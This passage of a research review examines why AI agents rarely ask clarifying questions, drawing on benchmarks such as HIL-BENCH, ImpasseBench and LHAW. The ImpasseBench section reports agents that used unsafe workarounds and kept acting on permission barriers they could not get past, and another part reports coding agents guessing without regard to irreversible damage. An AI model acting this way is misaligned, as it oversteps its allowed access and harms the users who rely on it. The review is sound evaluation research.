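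With Fang and colleagues' method, in which the model lists possible questions and then filters them, GPT-5.5's recall rose to 37% and its precision fell only to 50%. Its low recall under the ordinary prompt was therefore not simply an inability to think of relevant questions or to recognise them in a list. For GPT-5-mini, one of the most useful filters checked whether the request already answered the question. Without it, precision fell from 36% to 26%.

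Fang and colleagues' comparison of two scaffolds running Qwen3.8-27B gives the judgement view better support. The model asked unnecessary questions on 5% of the complete tasks in Claude Code and 32.5% in OpenHands. But it asked only slightly more of the needed questions in OpenHands (8.4%) than in Claude Code (6.3%).

### Telling which facts matter

*From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested more directly whether agents can tell important gaps from unimportant ones. Its 43 tasks are planning problems, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. A simulated operator holds facts that are missing from the request and the records. Only some of these facts change the best plan, though the others are worded similarly. Optimisation software determines which ones do, so the labels don't depend on an annotator's opinion.

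The four leading models that Zhou tested uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. When facts were missing, the models' first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts from the start.

This is some of the best evidence for a deficit in judgement, because these agents obtained information but were barely selective about it. However, an agent can't always know whether a fact matters before hearing it. Asking whether any driver is unavailable on Tuesday is sensible even if the answer turns out not to affect the schedule, so a perfect questioner would also uncover some irrelevant facts. An agent could also make a reasonable attempt to uncover a fact and fail because the operator left it out. Zhou modelled the operator on 19 people who, in 43% of their replies after seeing an incorrect plan, left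 out the fact that would have corrected it.

### Whether reluctance could explain the low recall

A defender of the learned-default view can reply that *HIL-BENCH* invites questions too weakly to show what models notice. Its prompt tells the agent to ask about what it cannot resolve, and a model trained to finish tasks alone may treat almost any guess as resolving the problem. The instruction resembles the neutral wording in *Ambig-SWE*. Claude Sonnet 3.5 seldom asked questions under that wording, but it was much better at telling incomplete reports from complete ones when the wording was firmer.

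*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested firmer instructions to ask on commercial coding agents, using *HIL-BENCH* tasks in May 2026. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7 had 3%. Some of these scaffolds discourage or block questions once coding has started. The researchers then added their own ask tool and guidance on asking. In the strongest version, they told the agent that it "MUST ask", that it would fail otherwise, and that it should not infer answers from the existing code.

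Codex's pass@3 rose to 53%, and its average number of questions per attempt rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Better instructions can make a model look harder for gaps, but they can't give it an ability it lacks. GPT-5.5 must therefore have been able to find many blockers that it ignored by default.

The extra questions also seem to have been reasonably well targeted. If the blocker calculation holds for Codex, a pass@3 of 53% implies a recall of about 67%, or 2.5 of the 3.8 blockers in an average task. At 4.7 questions per attempt, just over half would have been relevant. That is similar to GPT-5.5's precision of 53% in the original scaffold, where the instruction was milder and recall was 53%. The Codex figures are rough estimates, and its true recall and precision would be lower if its successes clustered as GPT-5.4's did.

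Claude Code responded very differently. Under the same strong wording, it asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached a pass@3 of 12%. Its best result with any wording was 15%. Changing what counted as an answer had more effect. The original guidance let it skip a question if it believed the code contained the answer. When the researchers ruled out even answers implied by the code, its pass@3 improved by 22%, presumably in relative terms. An agent that keeps mistaking a pattern in the code for the user's wishes has a problem of judgement, although a strong preference for working alone could lead to the same mistake.

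Trinh and colleagues conclude from these experiments that agents ask good questions but don't know when to ask them. That conclusion fits Claude Code better than Codex, whose pass@3 rose more than sevenfold when the instructions changed. No agent came close to its performance with full information, but the blocker calculation shows that an agent can fall well short of that level while finding most of the gaps.

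Newer models have made the original results out of date. In early December 2026, Scale Labs listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 80%, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77% and GPT-6 Astra at 65%. Part of the rise may come from a change in the test, because the same list shows Claude Opus 4.6 at 38% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 35%, up from 24% and 20% in the paper, without explanation. Even allowing for that, the best models must now be finding most of the blockers when the prompt tells them to ask.

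The improvement doesn't show whether the models have gained judgement or become less reluctant to ask. GPT-6 Astra rarely asked on the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, although it had an ask tool there too. The two benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their instructions, and either difference may explain its better result on *HIL-BENCH*.

### A comparison that would separate the two views

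To separate reluctance from poor judgement, researchers would need to run the same model on complete and incomplete versions of the same tasks, and change only how strongly the prompt encourages questions. The two views predict different results as the encouragement grows:

| Measure | If the model is reluctant to ask | If the model lacks judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recall on incomplete tasks | Rises | Rises only with many more questions |
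| Precision | Stays about the same | Falls |
| Ask rate on complete tasks | Stays low | Rises |

*HiL-Dynamics* comes close to this comparison, but it has no complete tasks, so it can't measure how often agents ask unnecessary questions. Its strongest prompt also states that the agent will fail unless it asks, which reveals that something is missing. A fairer prompt would state that some tasks are complete and others are not, and that a question is only a small burden on the user.

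Trinh and colleagues have already run every *HIL-BENCH* task with full information, but they report no questions from those runs. Repeating the runs with the ask tool available would show whether an agent that finds most of the blockers also refrains from asking when there are none. *Ambig-SWE* made this comparison only with gaps that were visible from the start, and the result depended on the model. Nobody has yet published the same comparison for gaps that appear only during the work.

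## The view that silence is a response to the situation the prompt describes

An agent may ask no questions because it has nobody to ask. When the prompt describes a job to do alone, silence can be a reasonable response, whereas reluctance and poor judgement are shortcomings of the model.

The default prompt in *Ambig-SWE* lists steps for the agent to follow, and none of them involves the user. The number of actions is also limited, so an agent that knows about the limit has a reason not to use one on a question that may go unanswered. In fact, nobody would have answered. A contractor who found an obviously incomplete note on the door and no phone number would probably also make a best guess and start work.

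On this view, the agent learns from an invitation that someone is available who knows more than the prompt contains, and that it may stop to ask. This changes the task, because repairing software from a note alone is a different job from repairing it with help from the person who wrote the note. A competent worker would ask more questions when help was available, so a higher ask rate after an invitation would not show that training had suppressed the agent's questions or that its judgement had improved.

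### When a question is worth asking

A simple rule, which does not come from any of the studies, captures the argument. An agent should ask if:

Chance of a reply × gain from the answer > cost of stopping

Suppose an answer would raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, and stopping to ask is as bad for the agent as losing 5 points. Asking is then worthwhile only if the chance of a reply is above 25%. With a prompt that mentions no user, the agent might put that chance at 5%, for an expected gain of 1 point from the answer. With an ask tool, it might put the chance at 90%, for an expected gain of 18 points, even though it understands what information is missing equally well in both cases.

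On a complete task an answer adds almost nothing, so the agent should stay silent even if a reply is certain. Under the learned-default view, too, an invitation should raise asking mainly on incomplete tasks, so a high separation is consistent with both views. But if silence is a response to the situation, telling the agent that somebody is available should be enough, and urging it to ask should add little. An agent that training has made reluctant may need urging even when it knows that somebody will answer.

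### OpenAI's written guidance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave, makes asking depend on the setting. It says a model can handle an unclear request by asking for details, stating assumptions or making an informed guess, among other options, but it offers this list for "interactive settings". The advice is also only a guideline, the lowest of the Spec's five levels of authority, so cues in the context can override it even when the prompt doesn't forbid questions.

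One of the Spec's examples is close to the default condition. A developer sends a short Python function through OpenAI's API and asks for a JavaScript translation, with only valid code in the reply. The right translation depends on where the code will run, which the developer hasn't specified. OpenAI labels a question about this as a violation. In the approved reply, the model writes code for Node.js, a common way of running JavaScript outside a browser, and states that assumption in a comment. If another program uses the output, a question would probably break that program.

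Even when a user is there to answer, OpenAI does not always want the model to ask a question. If a user wants help with a Valentine's card for a husband, the model should ask about the tone and special memories. If a user asks about popular colleges in Rochester, it should assume Rochester, New York, and mention that the user may have meant another one. In general, the model should look for missing information in the context or other sources before asking, and ask only if it is still uncertain. Unless the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious or the task is too unclear, it should attempt the task and explain what would help it do better.

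For longer tasks, OpenAI requires the user and the model to share an understanding of what the model may do alone and when it must pause for clarification. The product's design can establish this understanding, or the model can propose it. In an example about a London trip, the model lists the dates, the hotel area and a $4,000 budget, then waits for the user's approval before booking anything. An agent in the default condition has no such agreement, so it has to infer one from a list of coding steps.

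The Spec is good evidence that OpenAI wants its models to ask less in some settings than in others. It is weaker evidence about why they stay silent, because OpenAI says it trains its models to follow the Spec but the released ones do not yet fully follow it. For example, the Spec calls for more caution when a mistake would be costly or irreversible, but the agents in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, including OpenAI's Codex, took little account of the possible damage.

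The Spec has distinguished between settings since OpenAI introduced it. Its original default behaviors included asking clarifying questions "when necessary" and supporting the different needs of interactive chat and programmatic use. The 2025 wording is no longer current, because OpenAI reorganised the document around five values in October 2026 (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

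If training on such a document makes a model silent when no user seems to be present, the silence is both a learned default and a response to the situation. The model would have learned a rule about when to ask, rather than a general habit of not asking. Developers could get more questions by saying in the prompt that a user is available, without retraining the model.

### ImpasseBench: agents that can hand a problem to a person

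ImpasseBench, which Chen and colleagues introduced in October 2026, is the largest test of what agents do when they learn that a person can help. It measures requests for help with obstacles, not questions about what the user wants. The researchers give agents complete task descriptions and create the obstacles by interfering with the computer environment.

The study added twelve kinds of fault to 102 solvable repair tasks from ten Python projects. Six are lasting barriers that only outside help can remove, such as a source folder that the agent has no permission to change. Three prevent testing but still allow useful edits, two clear up if the agent tries again, and in the last, the reported bug is already absent. Eight model configurations worked on the tasks for up to 80 steps each, with and without a tool for handing the problem to a person, which produced 19,371 runs.

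For each barrier, the researchers defined what evidence is enough to show that an agent needs help. For the protected folder, the agent must have had an edit refused and must also have either seen who owns the files or failed to change their permissions. A program checks each run's log and marks the step at which the agent has seen enough.

Without the tool, 98.6% of runs with a lasting barrier reached this point, after an average of 7.5 steps, yet 33.5% still used all 80 steps. Adding the tool cut the share that ran out of steps from 34.0% to 6.7%. (The 34.0% is slightly higher than the 33.5% because this comparison leaves out pairs in which either run lacked sufficient evidence.) After the evidence was sufficient, agents made an average of 17.5 further calls to the terminal or file editor with the tool, down from 38.9 without it. They also used unsafe workarounds much less often with the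 tool.

The agents gathered evidence just as quickly and about as often in both conditions, so the tool changed what they did with the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra graded the written requests without being told which model wrote them. It found that 99.7% fully described the obstacle and all of them specified the help required. These results fit the idea that an agent can identify its problem and still not ask for help until the situation offers a way to do so.

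The agents were also selective, handing over the task in about 72% of runs with a lasting barrier but in only 10 of 816 runs in which the working environment failed twice and then recovered. GPT-5.6 Terra made nine of those ten unnecessary requests. The agents targeted their requests better than most models targeted clarifying questions, but the need for help was also much easier to see, because a refused edit produces an error message and a missing requirement usually doesn't.

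The next table shows the results for lasting barriers. The figures for hitting the limit with the tool are calculated from the published rates and changes. A few of the runs counted in those figures ended because the agent sent three replies in a row without using a tool.

| Model | Hit the limit, no tool | Hit the limit, with tool | Change in calls after sufficient evidence | Handed the task over |
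|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 25.8% | −30.4 | 68.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.1% | 13.8% | −45.0 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48.8% | 12.2% | −30.4 | 82.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 0.5% | −42.4 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 0.0% | −6.8 | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 0.0% | −8.9 | 93.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 0.6% | 0.4% | −4.2 | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.6% | 0.0% | −0.9 | 19.7% |

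The tool had almost no effect on Qwen3-Coder 30B. The limit figures are not evidence of this, because the model hardly ever reached the limit. Without the tool, it ended 96.5% of these runs by declaring its work unverified, which Chen and colleagues accept as an honest ending. Even with the tool and instructions to use it for this kind of problem, it handed over the task in only one run in five.

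A follow-up experiment on this model is harder to reconcile with the situational view. The model attempted 102 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with the same tool and instructions in both conditions. In one condition, once a monitoring program had sufficient evidence, it added a reminder to review what work was still possible and a request form with the error messages already filled in. On tasks with lasting barriers, this raised the hand-over rate from 16.3% to 42.5%. Because the model had the same access to help in both conditions, not knowing about it can't explain the requests that appeared only with the reminder. The researchers removed the obstacle whenever they accepted a request, and the share of these tasks that the model solved rose from 7.6% to 21.8%.

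Kimi K2.5 also showed signs of a habit that the new information did not fully remove. When the working environment failed permanently near the start, the model made an average of 70.6 further calls without the tool and 44.8 with it. In both cases, about four fifths of the calls exactly repeated an earlier one. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 74 further calls without the tool and 3 with it.

The effect of the tool also depended on the obstacle. When the agent had no permission to edit the source files, the tool raised the share of runs with an acceptable ending from 17.9% to 72.9%. When a required package was missing, the share was 43.9% without the tool and 39.8% with it, a difference that chance could explain. The agents had the same offer of help in both cases, but with a missing package they could still edit the code, which may have made help seem less necessary.

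ImpasseBench does not show which part of the invitation worked, because the tool came with instructions to use it. Permission to stop was probably not enough by itself, since agents without the tool could already end the run and report that they hadn't verified their work. But the function for doing so is called "task_complete", and an agent that couldn't edit a single file might reasonably think it didn't apply. A clearer test would tell some agents only that a person is available, and urge others to write down questions that nobody will read until the work is finished.

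### How people handle unclear instructions

People also seldom ask when language is ambiguous, even when somebody is there to answer. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* examined about 100 typed conversations in which an "architect" who can see a target structure explains to a "builder" how to make it from coloured blocks. The conversations contained 40 expressions with more than one possible referent, such as "that" or "the red end". Only one was followed by a clarifying question on a related subject. Yet 77% of the conversations contained a clarifying question, typically about the task itself, such as the colour or direction of the blocks, so the builders weren't reluctant to ask in general.

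A wrong guess did little harm for the builders because the architect was watching and could correct it. In one conversation, the architect wanted blocks on each side of "the previous one". The builder chose the wrong block, the architect objected, and the builder fixed it and asked "like that?" A coding agent in the default condition gets no such correction, so a wrong guess can affect everything it does afterwards. The comparison supports the idea that sensible askers take their circumstances into account, but it does little to justify agents guessing when nobody is watching.

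The study also put language models in the builder's place, and they asked about ambiguous references more often than people did. Llama 3.3 70B asked relevant questions about five of the 16 ambiguous references to objects in the scene, while the human builders asked about none. However, the prompt told the models that they "MUST include a question" if an instruction was potentially unclear, and the required reply format had a field for one, so the result doesn't show that models are naturally more inclined to ask. Even with this instruction, Llama 2 13B asked about none of the 16 unless it was also prompted to reason step by step.

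### Silence with a user present, and questions with nothing missing

The situational view explains many of the cases where a small change to a model's setup greatly changes how often it asks. The same models asked more in one *AM-Bench* scaffold than in the others, and agents in Li and colleagues' browser tasks asked more when the user wanted to review the work first. Some commercial coding scaffolds discourage or block questions, so agents in them stay silent partly because they are complying with the scaffold. Notes that describe the user as busy or waiting also change how many questions agents ask.

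This view explains the silence of older chat models much less well. Somebody who has just typed a request is plainly there to answer questions, yet GPT-4o almost never asked any in *HumanAgencyBench*, while GPT-5 usually did. The situation was identical, so the difference must come from the models.

Some agents also stay silent when told that somebody will answer. Qwen 3 Coder stayed silent under every wording in *Ambig-SWE* that made asking optional, and GPT-5.3-Codex asked very little in *HIL-BENCH*. GPT-5.3-Codex may have missed most of the blockers, which would be a failure of judgement, but nothing suggested that it was working alone.

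Claude Sonnet 3.5's results test more directly whether information about the user is enough to make a model ask. The neutral wording in *Ambig-SWE* told the model that it could ask, but its ask rate on shortened tasks rose from 19% to 91% under the moderate wording, which urged it to ask. The user was equally available in both cases, so most of the increase came from the urging, as the learned-default view predicts.

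A defender of the situational view could plausibly reply that the firmer wording also conveys information, because it suggests that the user won't mind an interruption and that details are likely to be missing. But this reply makes the view very hard to refute, since almost any change in wording could count as information about the situation.

The situation alone also can't explain why Llama 3.1 70B asked questions about complete tasks. Under the strongest wording in *Ambig-SWE*, it asked about nearly all the complete reports, perhaps because it treated asking as part of the job, but Claude Sonnet 4 hardly ever did so with the same wording.

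The situational view is stronger as a criticism of how researchers measure default silence. If nobody can answer, the agent is right not to ask, and a low ask rate doesn't indicate a fault. A fairer test of the default would give the agent a user who can answer and a prompt that neither encourages nor discourages questions. *PersonaCUABench* comes close to this because its agents always had an ask tool. Most of them still rarely asked on information tasks.

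## How stable the recovered asking is across tasks, users and long sessions

A model that asks clarifying questions when invited to may stop when the task, user or scaffold changes, even if the invitation stays the same. If so, its ask rate on one benchmark is a poor predictor of how often it will ask elsewhere.

Most of the evidence comes from *LHAW*, which Pu and colleagues released in February 2026. They ran the same models on three kinds of task and gave them the same ask tool and the same note urging them to use it.

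### Three kinds of task with the same note

The tasks come from three existing benchmarks:

- Tool use (MCP-Atlas): the agent answers requests by calling tools on many connected services. There are 100 variants of 100 tasks.
- Office work (TheAgentCompany): the agent does jobs such as payroll in a simulated software company. There are 85 variants of 13 tasks.
- Software (SWE-Bench Pro): the agent repairs large codebases. There are 100 variants of 75 tasks.

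Each variant leaves out one or two details of the complete task. A detail can concern the goal (what to produce), a constraint (such as a threshold), an input (such as which file to use) or the context (such as the meaning of company jargon). Pu and colleagues chose tasks on which models did reasonably well with complete instructions, so a failure on a variant would probably come from the missing detail.

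In trial runs without the ask tool, agents failed every attempt on 121 variants (the critical ones), had mixed results on 94 and reliably solved the other 70 (the harmless ones).

The table shows how often each model asked when it had the tool. The "unsolved" columns show the share of variants the model failed on all three attempts without the tool, a rough measure of how often it needed an answer. The software tests did not include Claude Opus 4.5.

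| Model | Tool use: asked | Unsolved | Office: asked | Unsolved | Software: asked | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 58% | 87% | 66% | 81% | 31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 61% | 79% | 71% | 11% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 53% | 48% | 68% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 54% | 18% | 68% | 12% | 31% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 56% | 32% | 68% | 0% | 27% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked almost as often as GPT-5.2 on office tasks, but hardly ever on software tasks. Gemini 3 Flash asked half the time on tool-use tasks and never on software tasks. With 100 variants per benchmark, chance could shift a rate by about 9 percentage points, which is too little to explain these differences.

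The kind of task may not be the only cause of the differences between benchmarks, because each benchmark has its own scaffold. Li and colleagues used the same scaffold throughout their browser tests, and Claude Opus 5.5 still asked 38 points more often on action tasks than on information tasks. But many of those questions only confirmed a final step.

### Problems with the published rates

Some of the rates in the table are probably too high. The 73% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 would mean that it asked in 219 of 300 tool-use runs, but Pu and colleagues report only 186 questions in 167 runs, which gives a rate of 56%. The 73% may be the share of variants on which the model asked in at least one of the three attempts.

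The office rates have a similar problem. Judging by the published gain per question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in about half of its office runs and GPT-5.2 in about a third. Pu and colleagues also report two office rates for GPT-5.2, 87% and 73%, with identical success rates. The software rates are consistent with the question counts.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 therefore does seem to ask less often on software tasks, but the drop, from roughly half of runs to 11%, looks smaller than the one in the table. GPT-5.2's rate of asking may vary much more than its published range of 81% to 97%.

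### Whether the software tasks needed questions

Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have asked less often on software variants than on tool-use variants because it needed help less often. Only 31 of the 100 software variants are critical, compared with 50 of the 100 tool-use variants, and the model solved 79% of the software variants without help. If it had asked only about variants it couldn't solve alone, its ask rate would have fallen by 40 points, from about 61% on tool-use variants to 21% on software variants, which could account for most of the actual fall.

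The same calculation gives a drop of 23 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 29 for Gemini 3 Flash. Their published ask rates fell by about 50 points each, so a reduced need for answers explains only around half of the fall.

As a more direct test of the innocent explanation, the next table shows the share of the 31 critical software variants that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | No ask tool | With ask tool | Complete instructions |
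|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 71% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45% | 48% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26% | 52% | 84% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39% | 35% | 80% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 left about half of the critical software variants unsolved, although it could ask questions and could solve nearly all of the tasks when given complete instructions. It asked in at most 33 of the 93 runs on these variants, an upper bound that assumes all its questions were about them. On critical tool-use variants, the ask tool raised its success rate from under 10% to about 60%. So it asked too little on software, even though many of the software variants needed no question.

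GPT-5.2's result shows that the answers were useful, but the comparison overstates its improvement. Without the tool, it solved 0% of the critical variants and 100% of the others, which suggests that Pu and colleagues sorted the software variants into these groups using GPT-5.2's own runs. Variants that it failed by chance would then count as critical, and it would have solved some of them later even without answers.

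Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions on software, but its score still changed by 4 to 9 points in each of the three groups when it had the tool, which gives an idea of how much these scores vary by chance. Gemini 3 Pro's gain on critical variants is well above that, but its score fell by 14 points on the variants with mixed results, so the gain may not be entirely due to the answers it received.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's silence on software tasks is consistent with a habit learned from coding, like the fixed routine that Vijayvargiya and colleagues saw in Qwen 3 Coder. It could also be a mistake of judgement, because a codebase contains many patterns that an agent can take for the user's wishes, while a request for a payroll file offers fewer clues.

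Whether agents ask may also depend on how a detail goes missing. All 285 variants have details deleted, but in a test on office tasks, Pu and colleagues also replaced details with vague phrases such as "the file". Gemini 3 Flash failed every attempt on 173 of these versions, compared with 146 of the versions with deletions. Pu and colleagues suggest that agents are more likely to guess confidently when a phrase is vague because a deletion is easier to notice. If they are right, agents would ask less often about the vague wording that real users write, but the experiment did not measure asking.

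### What each question was worth

Pu and colleagues also measure how much the questions helped:

Gain per question = rise in pass@3, in percentage points ÷ number of questions asked

| Model | Tool use | Office | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.15 | 0.08 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.15 | 0.10 | no questions |
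| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

How much a model's questions help is no more stable than how often it asks them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest gain per question on tool use, but its questions on software brought no overall gain.

The measure also favours models that ask few questions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.24 on office tasks with about 20 questions and an improvement on four of the 85 variants. GPT-5.2's questions had the lowest average value on tool use, but it gained 32 points there, as much as any other model.

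GPT-5.2 seems to ask when it doesn't need to. It asked in 280 of the 300 tool-use runs, but only 240 of the 300 involved critical or mixed variants, so it must have asked in at least 40 of the 60 runs on harmless variants. Pu and colleagues used a language model to judge the questions. It found excessive questions in 38% of the runs where GPT-5.2 asked questions, compared with 8% of those where Gemini 3 Flash did.

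### Users who are waiting and users who are busy

Pu and colleagues tested the effect of the user's situation by adding one of three descriptions of the user to Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions on the tool-use tasks. The score in the table is the average share of each task's checks that the agent passed, and the gain is relative to runs without the ask tool.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in score (points) | Gain per 100 questions |
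|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 | 9.6 |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 | 9.9 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 | 12.5 |
| Very busy | 124 | 16.7 | 13.5 |

These counts support the view that agents respond to the situation in the prompt, but each description of the user's availability came with an instruction. For example, the prompt that described a waiting user also included an instruction not to guess. The experiment can't separate the effect of availability from the effect of the instructions.

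The last questions added little, which the averages don't show. Going from the busy user to no description brought 62 more questions and 6.6 more points, or about 11 points per 100 added questions. The waiting user brought another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points, or about 3 per 100.

The model also asked somewhat more often when the missing detail mattered more. It asked 0.99 questions per run about critical gaps when the user was waiting, and 0.22 about harmless gaps when the user was busy, but most of this difference comes from how the user was described. With the waiting user, the model averaged 0.89 questions per run overall. Half the runs had critical gaps, so it must have asked about 0.8 per run in the other half, where the answer was less likely to matter.

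The type of user may also affect how often agents ask, but there is little evidence on this. Li and colleagues varied the simulated users' age, education, income and time pressure. Older users left out more requirements than experts did. These omissions account for 22.9% of the cases in which older users' requests led to worse results, compared with 6.2% for experts. An agent would ideally ask older users more questions, but the published ask rates combine all users.

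### Scaffolds that make the agent plan

Pu and colleagues also ran GPT-5.2 on the office tasks with four ways of organising its work. CodeAct, the standard version, lets the agent act by writing code. ReAct makes it write down its reasoning before each action, Reflexion makes it assess its own work, and Plan & Execute makes it write a plan.

| Method | Ask rate, all variants | Critical variants | Harmless variants | Critical variants solved with ask tool |
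|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 73% | 74% | 58% | 17.5% |
| ReAct | 69% | 68% | 61% | 17.5% |
| Reflexion | 68% | 68% | 55% | 17.9% |
| Plan & Execute | 80% | 77% | 88% | 18.4% |

Planning raised the overall ask rate by 7 points over CodeAct. The rate rose by 3 points on critical variants and by 30 on harmless ones, where questions were least useful. There are only 15 harmless office variants, so the 30-point rise could be partly due to chance. Pu and colleagues suggest that planning reveals more uncertainty, but the results give no sign that it makes the agent more selective.

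Pu and colleagues also single out Reflexion and Plan & Execute as the best on critical variants when the agent can ask. However, their lead is less than one point, and a single variant accounts for about 2.5 points.

### Sessions in which the requirements emerge gradually

The *LHAW* variants lack one or two details, but in many real coding sessions the user starts with a rough idea and adds requirements after seeing the result. *SWE-INTERACT*, from June 2026, reproduces such sessions with 75 tasks from three coding benchmarks. Its simulated user imitates experienced developers who write short messages and care about exact details. This user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's code and usually raises one problem at a time.

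The prompt instructs the agent to get the requirements through an ask tool and continue until the user is satisfied. The test shows what happens to the information the agent obtains, but it can't show whether an agent would go on asking by choice, because the prompt requires it to talk to the user.

The best models, GPT 5.5, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 4.6, eventually addressed more than 90% of the requirements on average. Kimi K2.6 did much worse because it usually submitted its work after the user's first correction.

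The two strongest models nevertheless solved only about half as many tasks as they did with complete instructions. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7% and Opus 4.8 from 50.7% to 26.7%, averaged over runs with two models playing the user. They also took three to four times as many steps.

The gradual release of requirements may not be the main reason. The researchers repeated the test with a plain simulated user that revealed the requirements more readily. The next table compares the two users, both played by the same model.

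| Model | Complete instructions | Plain user | Exacting user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 48.0% | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 13.3% | 14.7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 25.3% | 20.0% |

With the plain user, GPT 5.5 already lost about 19 of the 23 points, and Opus 4.8 lost about 21 of the 28. With 75 tasks, the remaining differences between the two users could be due to chance. Something about working through a conversation seems to have hurt these models even when the user was fairly forthcoming.

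The researchers used GPT 5.5 to label the causes of 287 failed sessions, allowing more than one label per session. Technical bugs and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings made up 14%, and another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user never mentioned, which is a fault of the test.

In one session on a messaging library, the user asked the agent to make the program send a notification whenever it cancelled a consumer, a component that reads messages. Later the user asked for a way to promote one consumer over another and to send the same notification to the consumer that lost its place. The agent added the promotion but not the notification.

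Forgetting is a plausible cause of the drop, because an agent with complete instructions can find every requirement in one place. Technical bugs are harder to interpret, since agents with complete instructions make them too. The researchers don't give the same breakdown for runs with complete instructions, so we can't tell from the labels how much each problem contributed to the drop.

### Questions that come too late

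In a long session, an answer can also arrive after the agent has built on a wrong guess. Gulati and colleagues tested the effect of timing by giving agents the missing detail at fixed points, whether or not they asked for it. On tool-use tasks with an unclear goal, agents solved 78% when the answer came after 10% of the expected steps, close to the 80% they solved with complete instructions. They solved 50% when it came after 30% of the steps and 39% when it came after 70%, about the same as with no answer.

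Missing inputs were less urgent. Agents solved 46% of tasks with missing inputs when they got an answer early, 36% when they got one halfway through and 33% when they got none.

In separate sessions on office tasks, Gulati and colleagues let the models decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 50%. By then, an answer about the goal would have lost most of its value on the tool-use tasks.

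How much asking late hurts performance depends heavily on the task, however. On software tasks with an unclear goal, agents that got the answer after 90% of the expected steps still solved 71%, compared with 46% without it. Gulati and colleagues' general claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none doesn't hold there. Timing made little difference on the office tasks, where agents often failed even with complete instructions.

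### Repeated runs

There is almost no direct evidence on whether a model that asks about a task in one run will ask again in the next. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents can behave inconsistently across runs even when the instructions are clear, but it studied how agents carry out tasks, not whether they ask questions.

*LHAW* allows a rough estimate of how consistently an agent asks when it repeats a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted each of 100 tool-use variants three times and asked questions in 167 runs. Pu and colleagues do not state whether the 73% is the share of variants on which it asked at least once. If it is, the model asked in an average of 2.3 of its three attempts at each of those variants and stayed silent in about a quarter of the attempts.

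Gulati and colleagues' office sessions come closest to an independent repeat of *LHAW*. All three models asked much less often in these sessions than in *LHAW*, even though the sessions used some of the same office variants. Both studies used the same note urging the models to ask, so the note can't explain the difference.

Different ways of counting may explain part of the gap. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of Gulati and colleagues' sessions. At that rate, it would ask at least once in three independent attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.48³), which is close to Pu and colleagues' figure. The same calculation gives 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, still 25 points below their figure, and can't explain any of the gap for Gemini 3 Flash. The choice of tasks or details of the scaffold could explain the rest.

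### Unhelpful answers and real users

Bad answers go together with worse results. In Li and colleagues' browser tests, cases in which the simulated user contradicted the task averaged a score of 0.14, compared with 0.29 for other cases in which the agent asked questions. But none of these studies measures whether an agent asks less after a useless or wrong answer.

Evidence from real users is also thin, and simulated users are an imperfect substitute. According to Li and colleagues' summary, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaced the simulated customers in an existing benchmark with 451 people. The simulated customers were wordier and more polite than the real people, and gave more complete information at the start. An agent working for real people may therefore have more to ask about and get shorter answers.

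Questions can also change how carefully people check the result. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of 180 people, participants noticed 40% of the errors in a model's responses when it had asked clarifying questions first and 50% when it had not. They also wrote follow-up requests less often, in 40% of trials compared with 54%. A user who has answered questions may assume the model has understood.

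Well-chosen questions can help people, at least in image generation. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) tested an assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions. A version trained with simulated users helped people match a reference image more closely, with fewer questions and in less time. Image generation doesn't involve a long series of actions, so we can't tell from this study whether an agent would keep asking during one.

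### Which changes matter most

The table ranks the measured effects by size, using the lower estimates where the published rates are doubtful.

| What changed | Model | Change in ask rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| From tool use to software, with a different scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 45 |
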